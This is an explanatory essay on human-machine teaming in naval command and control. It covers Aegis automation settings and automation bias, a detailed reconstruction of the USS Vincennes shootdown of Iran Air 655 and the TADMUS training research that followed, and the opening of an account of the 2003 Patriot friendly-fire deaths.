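# Human-machine teaming in naval command and control, and why trained operators still matter

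## How a warship decides whether to fire

Naval command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that a commander at sea uses to learn what is happening, decide what to do, and direct forces. Computers have done part of this work for decades. They pick objects out of radar returns, keep a running record of each one, rank them by danger, and on some ships can launch a missile without anyone pressing a button. People do the rest and are responsible for the result. Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and automated systems so that each can correct the other.

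Air defence puts that division under the most pressure. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, describe it as the fastest and most destructive fighting the US Navy trains for. They recall that two anti-ship missiles nearly sank the USS Stark in 1987, and that the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner a year later. A crew can fire too late or at the wrong target, and most measures that make one mistake rarer make the other more likely.

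### The watch and its steps

The combat information center is the compartment where a warship's crew combines sensor data and decides whether to fire. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated set of lessons for junior officers, lists five jobs for the center: gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. The lesson names fourteen sources, among them radar, sonar, lookouts, intercepted radio emissions, intelligence reports and the weather forecast, and much of the processing consists of discarding information.

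An engagement follows a fixed order. The crew detects something, tracks it, identifies it, judges what it intends, chooses a weapon, fires, and checks whether the shot worked. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for writers of ships' technical manuals, lists these functions as detection and entry, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and threat-to-weapon pairing, then engagement and engagement assessment.

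One operator runs the main radar, and another listens for radar signals that aircraft give off. When an aircraft appears and its radar returns hold steady, the system opens a track, a running record of its position, course, speed, height and assigned identity. That identity usually starts as "unknown".

The identification operator then tries to change it. The first tool is IFF (identification friend or foe). The ship sends a radio query, and the transponder of a friendly or civilian aircraft answers with a code. The answer can include the aircraft's type and height. According to the air warfare lesson in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an aircraft that fails to reply may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a broken transponder. IFF is therefore good at confirming friends but cannot confirm an enemy by itself. When ordered, the operator can also radio a question or a warning,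 and the crew treats what the aircraft does next as evidence.

Two officers judge a contact's intent: the air warfare coordinator, who manages identification for the ship, and the tactical action officer, who leads the watch. Calfee and Rowe cite earlier research in which air-defence officers matched each contact against mental templates built from 22 factors. Their own simulation of a watch team reduces these to a weighted sum of six: whether the contact is closing, its speed, its height, its electronic signal, where it came from, and its IFF mode. The team then compares the score with thresholds that move with the general level of alarm, and the weights change too. A score of 470 makes a contact neutral at the lowest threat level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. The model's numbers came from the advice of air-defence instructors and from fleet usage. They represent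 numerically how a crew's expectations affect what it concludes from the same evidence, which matters in every real case.

The next step is threat-to-weapon pairing, which the U.S. Department of Defense specification defines as assigning a threat to a particular weapon subsystem. A ship's system may support this step manually, semi-automatically or automatically. The tactical action officer normally gives the order to shoot. In its training lessons, the U.S. Navy describes this officer as the captain's representative for using the weapons and defending the ship. The captain appoints the officer in writing and usually grants the authority to release weapons at the same time. When the crew is at battle stations, the tactical action officer runs the combat information center and carries out the captain's directions. The captain may therefore take part in the decision to fire or may have delegated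 it weeks earlier. A missile supervisor fires on orders, and the watch checks whether the target's track has disappeared.

Calfee and Rowe count eleven people in this chain on a cruiser that coordinates air defence for a carrier group. Five detect and report, four classify, and orders travel back down. Each handover takes time, and someone may mishear. In their simulation, when the group's tactical action officer went from rested to exhausted, the time per task changed by only 4 percent on average, but the error rate changed by 67 percent. The simulation rests on interviews with five experts, so its results are closer to organised professional opinion than to measurement. Nine instructors who reviewed the fatigue result rated its realism at 5.6 out of 7.

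### Eighty-two seconds

How long does the chain have? Against a missile that skims the sea, the limit is the curve of the Earth. A standard approximation gives the distance at which a radar can first see a target:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres.

The constant, 4.12, allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. An antenna 16 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres give 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 82 seconds. This is the most time the ship can have, because it assumes that the radar detects the missile against the waves at the first possible moment.

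If identification takes 40 seconds, the missile comes 12 kilometres closer and 42 seconds remain. In Calfee and Rowe's simulation, an aggressive decision-maker takes up to 10 seconds to decide and a cautious one up to 30. At those limits, the aggressive officer has 32 seconds left. The cautious one has 12, and the missile is then under 4 kilometres away. In the remaining time, the crew must assign a weapon to the target and launch it, and the interceptor must reach the missile.

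A delay of a few seconds may also leave the ship no time for a second shot. In the simulation, each defensive missile has a 70 percent chance of hitting, and the ship fires two at a time. If the chances are independent, both miss 9 percent of the time, and firing a second pair reduces the chance that all miss to below 1 percent. If the missiles fail, the ship still has the Phalanx, an automatic gun with a simulated range of one nautical mile and a 50 percent chance of a hit. An incoming missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about six seconds. These figures don't describe real weapons, because Calfee and Rowe simplified the equipment to avoid using classified data.

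Warning time depends on the antenna's height and the target's speed and altitude. Raising the antenna to 25 metres adds 14 seconds. Doubling the missile's speed halves the total to 41 seconds, and a 40-second identification then leaves only one. For an airliner cruising at 10,000 metres, the same formula gives a horizon of more than 400 kilometres, or close to half an hour of flight. The ship has far less warning if an aircraft has just taken off nearby or turns towards it late.

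A crew that is short of time also acts on only one of the three explanations for silence on IFF, that the contact is an enemy. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote a 1991 Navy training manual that says the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and tells officers to get as many air units as possible onto the contact. If there is no time for that and no correct reply comes, the manual says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

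### What Aegis does by itself

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, is the usual example of how far a navy has automated this sequence. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a single system "from detection to kill", with a radar that searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time and can follow more than 100 targets. A watch team could not keep that many tracks up to date by hand.

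The crew uses "doctrines" to choose how much of the rest to hand over. In Aegis, these are rules that people write in advance and switch on when they want them. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe the settings roughly as follows.

| Setting | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track | Weigh location, speed, IFF and emissions, and assign an identity |
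| IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Sends IFF queries in a chosen area, assigns identities by rule, removes tracks that fit the criteria for clutter such as weather | Switch each doctrine on or off, and can still identify tracks themselves |
| Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main defensive missile) | Identifies threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Order each engagement by hand |
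| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets the set parameters | Can halt the engagement |

A system with a human in the loop fires only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, an older draft chapter from MIT by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, calls these management by consent and management by exception. On the Aegis scale, Auto-Special puts a person on the loop for the shot, while every setting above it in the table, from Auto SM up, keeps a person in the loop.

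Under Auto SM, an officer formally approves the shot, but software may already have identified the track, kept it on the screen while removing others, and marked it as dangerous. The approval adds a check only if the officer knows something the software did not use or has time to recheck what it did use. In 2003, crews of the Army's Patriot missile system were formally in the loop but still confirmed at least one engagement of a wrongly identified track.

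With Auto-Special, people exercise their judgement in advance, when they write the parameters. Calfee and Rowe describe its purpose as cutting reaction time and human error when a fast anti-ship missile appears very close to the ship. It removes the 40 seconds otherwise spent on identification. This trade-off looks reasonable for a missile skimming 4 metres above the sea, since airliners do not cruise that low. It gets worse as the parameters widen to include heights and speeds at which other aircraft fly.

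Aegis is one of many such systems. The Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes another, the Ship Self-Defense System, which either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and launches decoys itself. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, lists Patriot and the Harpy class of loitering munitions among the weapons that can engage without a person triggering each shot. According to the *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015), at least 30 countries had supervised automatic defences against attacks too quick for a person to answer. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American rules do not require a human in the loop, although officials and analysts often say they do.

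Removing the supervisor is more than a small further step. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, argues that to match what some people now propose, a navy would have to set an Aegis ship to full Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and send everybody ashore. Decades of experience with supervised automation don't show how it would perform with nobody there to switch it off.

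### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Whether to give a task to a person or to software depends largely on how each fails. Cummings and colleagues warn that with too little automation, people overload their working memory on routine tasks, fall back on biased shortcuts, treat similar cases differently, and get bored. With too much, their skills fade and they lose track of what is going on, so they are slow to diagnose a fault and take over. Cummings and colleagues also call the software brittle and literal, because it may not cope with an event its designers did not foresee.

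Calfee and Rowe argue against full automation of air defence because geography, environment and tactics vary too much between encounters, though they accept that modern missiles can be too fast for a human team to coordinate its response. In *Human Machine Interactions as Partnership*, a Naval Postgraduate School presentation, Gallup and Nissen say that the human recognises context and the machine resolves data. This division is perhaps too neat, because the context that matters in an air-defence decision, such as whether a civil flight is due or a friendly jet is returning, mostly reaches the officer through the same consoles and radio circuits as the data. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* divides the work by stage, predicting that automation will transform observing, orienting and acting, while deciding will still need a human "on the loop". These are all expert judgements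 about where people are useful, and they do not establish how well a given crew will do the part left to it.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report, defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee holds that the human should be in charge, because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and perform better when engaged. It judges that a team will outperform a person or a machine working alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input, and control it in time. Controlling it in time is hard when only 82 seconds are available.

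Some researchers object to calling the result a team. The committee reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the word misleads users about what designers can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the technology serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control. Gallup and Nissen write that calling people and autonomous systems teammates is a bit like saying that a driver teams with the car by switching on cruise control. In their view, what is called a team consists of algorithms designed in advance as decision aids. They would like a partnership in which human and machine exchange interpretations and the human has the final say.

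The National Academies committee grants that these arguments have merit but keeps the team metaphor. It replies that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, so a military team need not be all human. It defines a team by interdependence and does not require teammates to be equal in authority or ability. The committee does not count a soldier's gun, helmet or map as team members, although the soldier depends on them. To be a teammate, an AI system must be capable of interdependence and of some autonomy in carrying out its part.

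A ship's combat system only partly meets that test. Auto-Special has autonomy in execution, but mutual correction is weaker. If an officer says an aircraft is descending, a sailor who can see its altitude rising will normally object, whereas a console just keeps displaying the correct altitude, whether or not anyone reads it. The committee itself concedes that current AI systems fall well short of what an effective teammate needs. Shneiderman's worry therefore seems more practical for a watch officer, and the committee's view more useful to a designer, who can treat the missing abilities as a list of things to build.

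### Trusting it too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues write that as it grows, people watch both the system and the task less closely, hand over more than the designers intended, and in severe cases follow the system despite contradictory evidence.

An omission error is an operator's failure to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a small drone might fly in low over choppy water and meet the system's criteria for dropping a track as clutter. The system then removes its symbol from the display, and the operator, who is used to a clean screen, does not look for anything the system might have removed.

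A commission error occurs when an operator acts on a wrong machine recommendation. For example, a friendly helicopter might return to the ship with a dead transponder, and the identification doctrine marks it hostile. Auto SM alerts the crew, and the tactical action officer orders a missile fired without asking where the helicopter is.

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. After a week of false alarms from flocks of seabirds, a coordinator might dismiss the alert for a real missile. Kahn and colleagues call this "a bias against the automation" and cite the Vincennes, whose crew reported a descending military aircraft while Aegis showed the airliner climbing. But they also write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If so, the Vincennes is an imperfect example, because the crew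 missed a correct reading rather than seeing it and refusing to believe it. A navy would train against those two failures in different ways.

A navy wants its operators to have calibrated trust, which means relying on a system more or less depending on how accurate it is in the current conditions. The National Academies committee calls a similar idea "appropriate trust." An officer with calibrated trust might leave the drop-track doctrine running in open ocean but switch it off near a coast in heavy rain, where real contacts and clutter are easier to confuse. To make that choice, the officer has to know how the doctrine fails, and in what weather, before the track appears, because identification alone may use half the available time.

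The US Navy has tried to build that caution into its organisation. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and Kahn and colleagues note that they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The 1991 manual that says the IFF set may be faulty also says that its readers' training in combat systems never ends.

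## The USS Vincennes and the training research that followed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded on tape, second by second, the airliner's height, speed and transponder replies, and the buttons that many of the operators pressed. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) compared that record with the crew's testimony. The crew had reported a diving Iranian F-14 fighter, but the tapes showed that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder sent only the sort of code airliners use.

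When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* faulted overwrought sailors for misreading their radar data. That account fits the altitude error fairly well but the misidentification poorly, because the sailor who called the aircraft an F-14 took the code from the ship's own identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment.

### What the crew had reason to expect

Iran and Iraq had been attacking shipping in the Gulf since 1984, and American warships had escorted tankers there since 1987. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark, American commanders received revised rules that made clear they did not have to wait to be fired on. In the last week of June 1988, Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. F-14s flew from there every day between 25 June and 2 July. Intelligence reports also warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July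 weekend.

Two standing instructions gave crews even less reason to doubt that an unidentified aircraft was hostile. Local orders required ships to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Guidance from 1986 described the most serious danger as a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to behave normally until the last moment, so flying like an airliner did little to show that an aircraft was harmless.

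The ships knew much less about civil air traffic. Eighteen commercial routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, but the task force headquarters first sent its ships an airline timetable on 28 June, five days before the shooting. In the month to 2 July, the ships challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. These figures overstate the military share of the traffic because ships challenge whatever looks suspicious, but watch teams remember the aircraft they challenge.

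Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained, and the Navy had rated the ship in its highest state of readiness, but the crew had trained for a different problem. In an exercise off the Philippines in May, the Vincennes defended itself against 17 attacking aircraft amid ordinary air traffic. The crew sorted the aircraft mainly by IFF Mode IV, a secure mode that friendly military aircraft answer. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner would answer it, so the crew could not use it to tell the two apart. The Navy had also sent the ship out at short notice, and it missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally complete.

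### Seven minutes

The Vincennes went north that morning to support the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, which had watched 13 Iranian gunboats challenging merchant ships. At about 9:45 one of the boats fired on the cruiser's helicopter. (Times are Iranian local time, and miles are nautical.) The two warships closed on the boats, and some of the boats turned towards them. At 10:13, with permission from headquarters, the Americans opened fire. The Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

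Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, at 10:17. On earlier occasions the control tower had warned airliners about fighting, but it did not warn this one. The aircraft flew almost straight towards the cruiser.

| Time | Recorded distance and altitude | What people on the Vincennes did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Opened a track and labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
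| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Looked for the flight in the airline timetable |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military IFF code and an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept sending warnings |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began, late in this minute, to report a falling altitude |
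| 10:24:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turned the firing key five seconds later |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched the first of two missiles |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible air threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. At 10:20 a round jammed in one of the ship's two guns. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the crew put the rudder hard over at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center. Meanwhile, an Iranian patrol plane about 60 miles to the west was flying a course from which it could guide an attacker.

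Rogers held back once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Headquarters had agreed that he could fire at that distance, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would match a fighter. He could not wait much longer, because his missiles became less likely to hit inside 10 miles and Iran's Maverick missiles could reach a ship from 13 miles.

The American ships sent nine warnings. Five went out on a military distress frequency that commercial aircraft would not answer, according to headquarters' own briefing for arriving ships. Four went out on the civil distress frequency, the last of them from the frigate USS Sides. The civil warnings addressed an unknown aircraft by its course, speed and altitude, so a pilot had to work out that the ship meant him. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot probably wasn't listening to that frequency, since he was busy climbing and had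 to talk to two control centres. The lack of a reply was therefore as consistent with a busy airline crew as with an attacker. The ship could not easily check with air traffic control, because its only civil-band radio was tuned to the distress frequency and retuning it could take an hour.

### A reply from the wrong aircraft

IFF works in several modes. Any aircraft may use Mode III, and flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight. Mode II is for military use, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could use it. American intelligence had linked the Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s.

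At about 10:20 the identification supervisor saw the Mode II code 1100 on a small indicator that shows IFF replies, and he announced a possible F-14 on the internal voice circuit. Others remembered seeing the code too, but the ship's main combat computer never attached any Mode II code to the track.

The cause was probably a setting called the range gate. The indicator shows replies only from the distances the gate covers. When the supervisor selected the airliner just after take-off, he placed the gate over Bandar Abbas, and he kept the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the gate stayed over the airfield because an operator has to move it by hand. The weather that morning had also formed a duct, a layer of air that carries radio waves much further than usual. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have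 answered the ship's query, and its code would have appeared while the supervisor was looking at the airliner's track. Nobody could establish which aircraft had replied.

If this reconstruction is right, a real transponder sent the code, the indicator showed it correctly, and the supervisor matched it to the wrong aircraft. He should have moved the gate, but the equipment also made it look as if a single selection controlled both the symbol and the query, when the symbol moved and the query stayed in place. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate follow the selected track.

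### What the displays left people to work out

Rogers and his senior officers sat before four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed a track's position, course, speed and identity, and an operator could add a label of up to 24 characters, but they could not show altitude in real time. At about 10:20 an operator labelled the airliner "F-14". From then on, the officers' shared screens showed the mistaken identification without the altitude readings that counted against it.

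Flight 655 was well inside its 20-mile-wide airway, a little over 3 miles from the centre, but the screen in front of Rogers' air-defence adviser showed the airway as a single line. Rogers found the aircraft's distance from the centreline suspicious because the airliners he had seen before kept to the middle.

Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read the number, remember it, and read it again. Rogers did not normally use his own read-out because he thought his operators were better trained to use theirs. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the Navy should consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial data from the rest.

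Aegis never classed the airliner as a threat by its own rules. The rule that automatically labelled aircraft as assumed enemies applied to targets flying at 1,150 knots or more, and flight 655 never reached 400. No track set off an automatic alert during the engagement. People identified the aircraft, first from a standing order and then from a code. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and the ship's radar operators could not tell a large contact from a small one. Aegis therefore made no judgement about what the aircraft was, and should not be credited with being right about it. It measured the height correctly and stored the right code, but the crew had to infer the type of aircraft from details such as its steady climb along an airway.

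A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The Vincennes's system matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone who called up the airliner by its old number would then have read a different aircraft's height and speed.

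One operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when the distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of his shipmates later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the tapes never showed it above about 385. The similar speeds suggest that they may have confused the two aircraft, but the man who did most to spread the report of a descent remembered the change of number, and Fogarty found that the link never carried two aircraft under one number at the same time. The tapes can't settle the question because they did not preserve what Rogers, his air-defence adviser and the tactical action officer selected on their displays. The reused number is a possible source of the error, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the range gate.

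### The reports of a dive

Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped to manage the air picture, began reporting that it was descending, although his own read-out would have shown a steady climb. He used every gap on the voice circuit because he feared that the gunfight would make the officers forget the aircraft, and towards the end he was shouting.

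The air-defence adviser, an experienced officer, passed the reports to Rogers as fact without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. He later told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes, and they suggested scenario fulfilment. A person who is sure what is about to happen unconsciously reads, remembers or reports information so that it fits that expectation. On the Vincennes, intelligence warnings had prepared the crew for an attack, and the Mode II code convinced them that one was coming. They would have expected an F-14 that ignored warnings and kept coming to dive at some point, and the coordinator reported a dive.

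The crew's memories give this some support. Several men recalled the airliner at about 7,800 feet when they fired, roughly 5,000 feet too low. Fogarty traced one of these memories to a real reading. The aircraft did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. The sailor had remembered the altitude correctly but placed it before the launch. The ship's official message that evening, hours after the fighting, still reported an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the Pentagon's first public account had the aircraft diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. By then so many people had passed the figure on that their agreement was weak evidence for it.

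Fogarty suggested a simpler explanation for the coordinator's own numbers. The coordinator might have swapped altitude and range on his read-out, or called out only the range while others took it for altitude. This fits well with his description of a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what a listener would get by hearing "eleven, ten, nine" miles as thousands of feet. It also fits his memory that the missiles launched when the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and 10 miles away.

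A swap like that explains where the false numbers came from, but not why nobody questioned them. Everyone had heard that the aircraft was climbing through 11,000 feet, then it seemed to be dropping, and several consoles showed the correct figure. The crew's expectations better explain why nobody spoke up, though this is a medical opinion that the two specialists formed after the hearings had closed, and nobody could rerun the crisis to test it. The two explanations also call for different remedies. An arrow on a screen would probably catch a swapped number, but a crew that thinks it already knows what it is looking at may ignore the arrow too.

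Rogers had unintentionally weakened the check that should have caught the mistake. For the Gulf deployment, he moved his best air-defence officer into a post where he advised Rogers directly and monitored the air picture for the whole force. An inexperienced officer who had learned the job by doing it became the ship's air warfare coordinator. The adviser also had to talk to headquarters by radio about the air and surface fight. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, concluded in his endorsement that the change removed a second look at the reports.

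The tapes show that the new coordinator repeatedly pressed "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. Another operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, but the system rejected every request because the coordinator had not completed the authorisation. It assigned the radar only after Rogers had turned the key. The aircraft had seemed to veer after Rogers ordered the crew to illuminate it with radar, and the adviser had taken this as evidence that it was hostile. According to the tapes, however, the Vincennes had no guidance radar on the aircraft at that time.

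### Whether the right altitude would have changed the decision

The officers who reviewed the incident disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered to the decision to fire. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft 9 miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack.

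The timing supports Crowe's view on this point. The last correct report reached Rogers at about 10:23:45, and he turned the key 20 seconds later. The coordinator said he reported the descent when the airliner was 11 miles away, which was at about the moment Rogers turned the key. Nearly three minutes earlier, Rogers had told headquarters that he intended to fire.

Identifying the aircraft as an F-14 probably did more harm. Crowe played this down too, arguing that a captain has to treat an "assumed enemy" much as he would an F-14. But headquarters agreed to the shooting partly because the ship had reported an F-14, and headquarters had no data of its own to check the report. The label also changed the warnings, which by 10:22 were addressing an "Iranian F-14" on the military frequency, and it made doubts easier to dismiss. At about 10:21 an officer in the combat information center saw the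 altitude rising, jumped up and called out that this might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

The crew of the Sides reached a different conclusion from much the same evidence. Its operators read a Mode III code, watched the aircraft climb, and took it for a regular Iranian airline flight. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat to his ship based on its path, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and what earlier flights had done. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the patrol plane. The comparison favors the Sides crew, because their ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't flying straight at it. Still, the case shows that trained people with less advanced equipment could read the signs correctly.

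Two men on the frigate Sides said they had told their tactical action officer about the airliner, but he did not remember hearing it. One witness described people in the frigate's combat information center shouting about a commercial aircraft. Nothing in the timeline suggests that the Vincennes crew learned of this before the ship fired its missiles.

### What the Navy did next

Fogarty found no negligence. Crist's endorsement had led to an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it, according to the memorandum at the front of Fogarty's report. That left equipment and training to correct. Fogarty recommended changes to the displays and the IFF gate, and he wanted the Navy to train crews to fight with airliners nearby. He suggested that in live missile exercises some of the target drones could fly like commercial aircraft, with the proper codes, close to simulated enemies.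 He also asked for research into stress on modern warships. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure how overload affects the players.

The research became the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who worked on one of its training systems, trace the programme to both the Vincennes and the Stark incidents, so it had to address failures to recognise an attack as well as mistaken shots.

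The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego and the Naval Training Systems Center in Orlando shared the early work. The San Diego plan put measurement first and left several later tasks undefined until the first results came in. Researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated consoles in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. They ran teams through scripted air-defence scenarios in which they varied the workload and the ambiguity of the contacts and could degrade particular sensors. The computers recorded each person's actions, and the researchers sorted the mistakes with a method that accident investigators use.

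The baseline tests used tense peacekeeping scenarios close to shore, much like the Gulf in 1988. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the existing systems served experienced decision-makers poorly. This matters to the attempt to blame the Vincennes' sailors, because if experienced officers also struggle with the standard displays in a laboratory, replacing an inexperienced officer with a better one solves only part of the problem.

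Morrison and colleagues designed their prototype display around two ways experienced people seem to make decisions. In recognition-primed decision-making, an officer matches a situation to a familiar pattern and acts on the first response that seems workable. In explanation-based reasoning, which suits more unusual cases, the officer builds a story that accounts for the evidence and checks whether it is coherent. Fleet officers and other practitioners helped with the design. The display's six parts combined raw data for particular tasks, set out possible explanations of a contact, and let the user compare them. The display also prompted the user when a response was due and linked each alert more clearly to its place on the map.

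On the Vincennes, a display of that sort might have listed the Mode II code and the unanswered warnings under "fighter", and the steady climb, the airway and the Mode III code under "airliner". Rogers would have seen that the case for a fighter relied heavily on one code that had not reappeared. The same design could also mislead, because it would have assembled the fighter explanation too, and a neat list can look more convincing than the signals behind it. Its usefulness would depend largely on whether it showed that the Mode II code had appeared only once, and only on the separate indicator.

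In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Schmorrow (1998) examined the separate question of whether officers could use the display comfortably. An officer can find a screen easy to use and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

McCarthy and colleagues describe an interactive trainer that teaches sailors facts and procedures at their own pace. For an identification supervisor, a fact might be that an airliner can't send a Mode II code, and a procedure might be to move the range gate whenever the track moves. The Navy wanted such training aboard ship because budgets and crews had shrunk while overseas operations had grown. Self-paced study suits an error like the supervisor's better than one like the adviser's. The adviser knew how to read an altitude, but he needed the habit of checking a shouted report from a man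 he trusted, or a colleague who would check it for him. People learn to make such checks by practising together and going over their mistakes afterwards.

Training and displays can also interfere with each other. A crew that practises on the old consoles learns to track altitude trends mentally. That habit may be useless on a new console, or it may save the crew when the display fails. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans to study the combination in the programme's last phase and write guidelines for using the two together.

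Researchers in the laboratory could answer some questions that the investigators could not. They knew what each simulated aircraft was, so they could count both wrong engagements and missed attacks, and they could run the same scenario with different teams. To show that a display or a course helps, they would have to compare teams with and without it and find that it reduced wrong engagements without increasing missed attacks. The baseline result shows that teams needed help, but it does not show how much any display or course would help them.

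Applying such results at sea takes more caution. Six workstations reproduce only part of a watch team. On the Vincennes, so many stations had joined the main voice circuit that it degraded, and the crew had to switch between two channels. The ship was heeling and firing its guns, and people believed they might die within a minute. A simulator can add noise and time pressure, but participants know that no missile is coming. They may also suspect that an experiment inspired by the Vincennes will include an airliner, while Rogers' crew expected nearly the opposite that morning. A more realistic test would hide a single airliner among weeks of military contacts and give the crew good reason to expect an attack.

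## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missiles hit two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The soldiers operating the system believed displays that showed enemy missiles that weren't there. This was nearly the reverse of the mistake made by the crew of the Vincennes, who had the right altitude on their consoles but believed a wrong one.

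Patriot is a ground-based system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which a soldier authorises each shot, resembles Auto SM on Aegis, and its automatic mode resembles Auto-Special.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. The system's job there was to stop short-range (tactical) ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

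### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly. The Ministry of Defence named them in *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* (2003).

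The RAF's board of inquiry reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board did not name the engagement mode, but it described the crew deciding and then launching, which suggests the mode was semi-automatic. The Defense Science Board, however, called Patriot's usual protocol in Iraq largely automatic. In either mode, the crew had a chance to prevent the shot.

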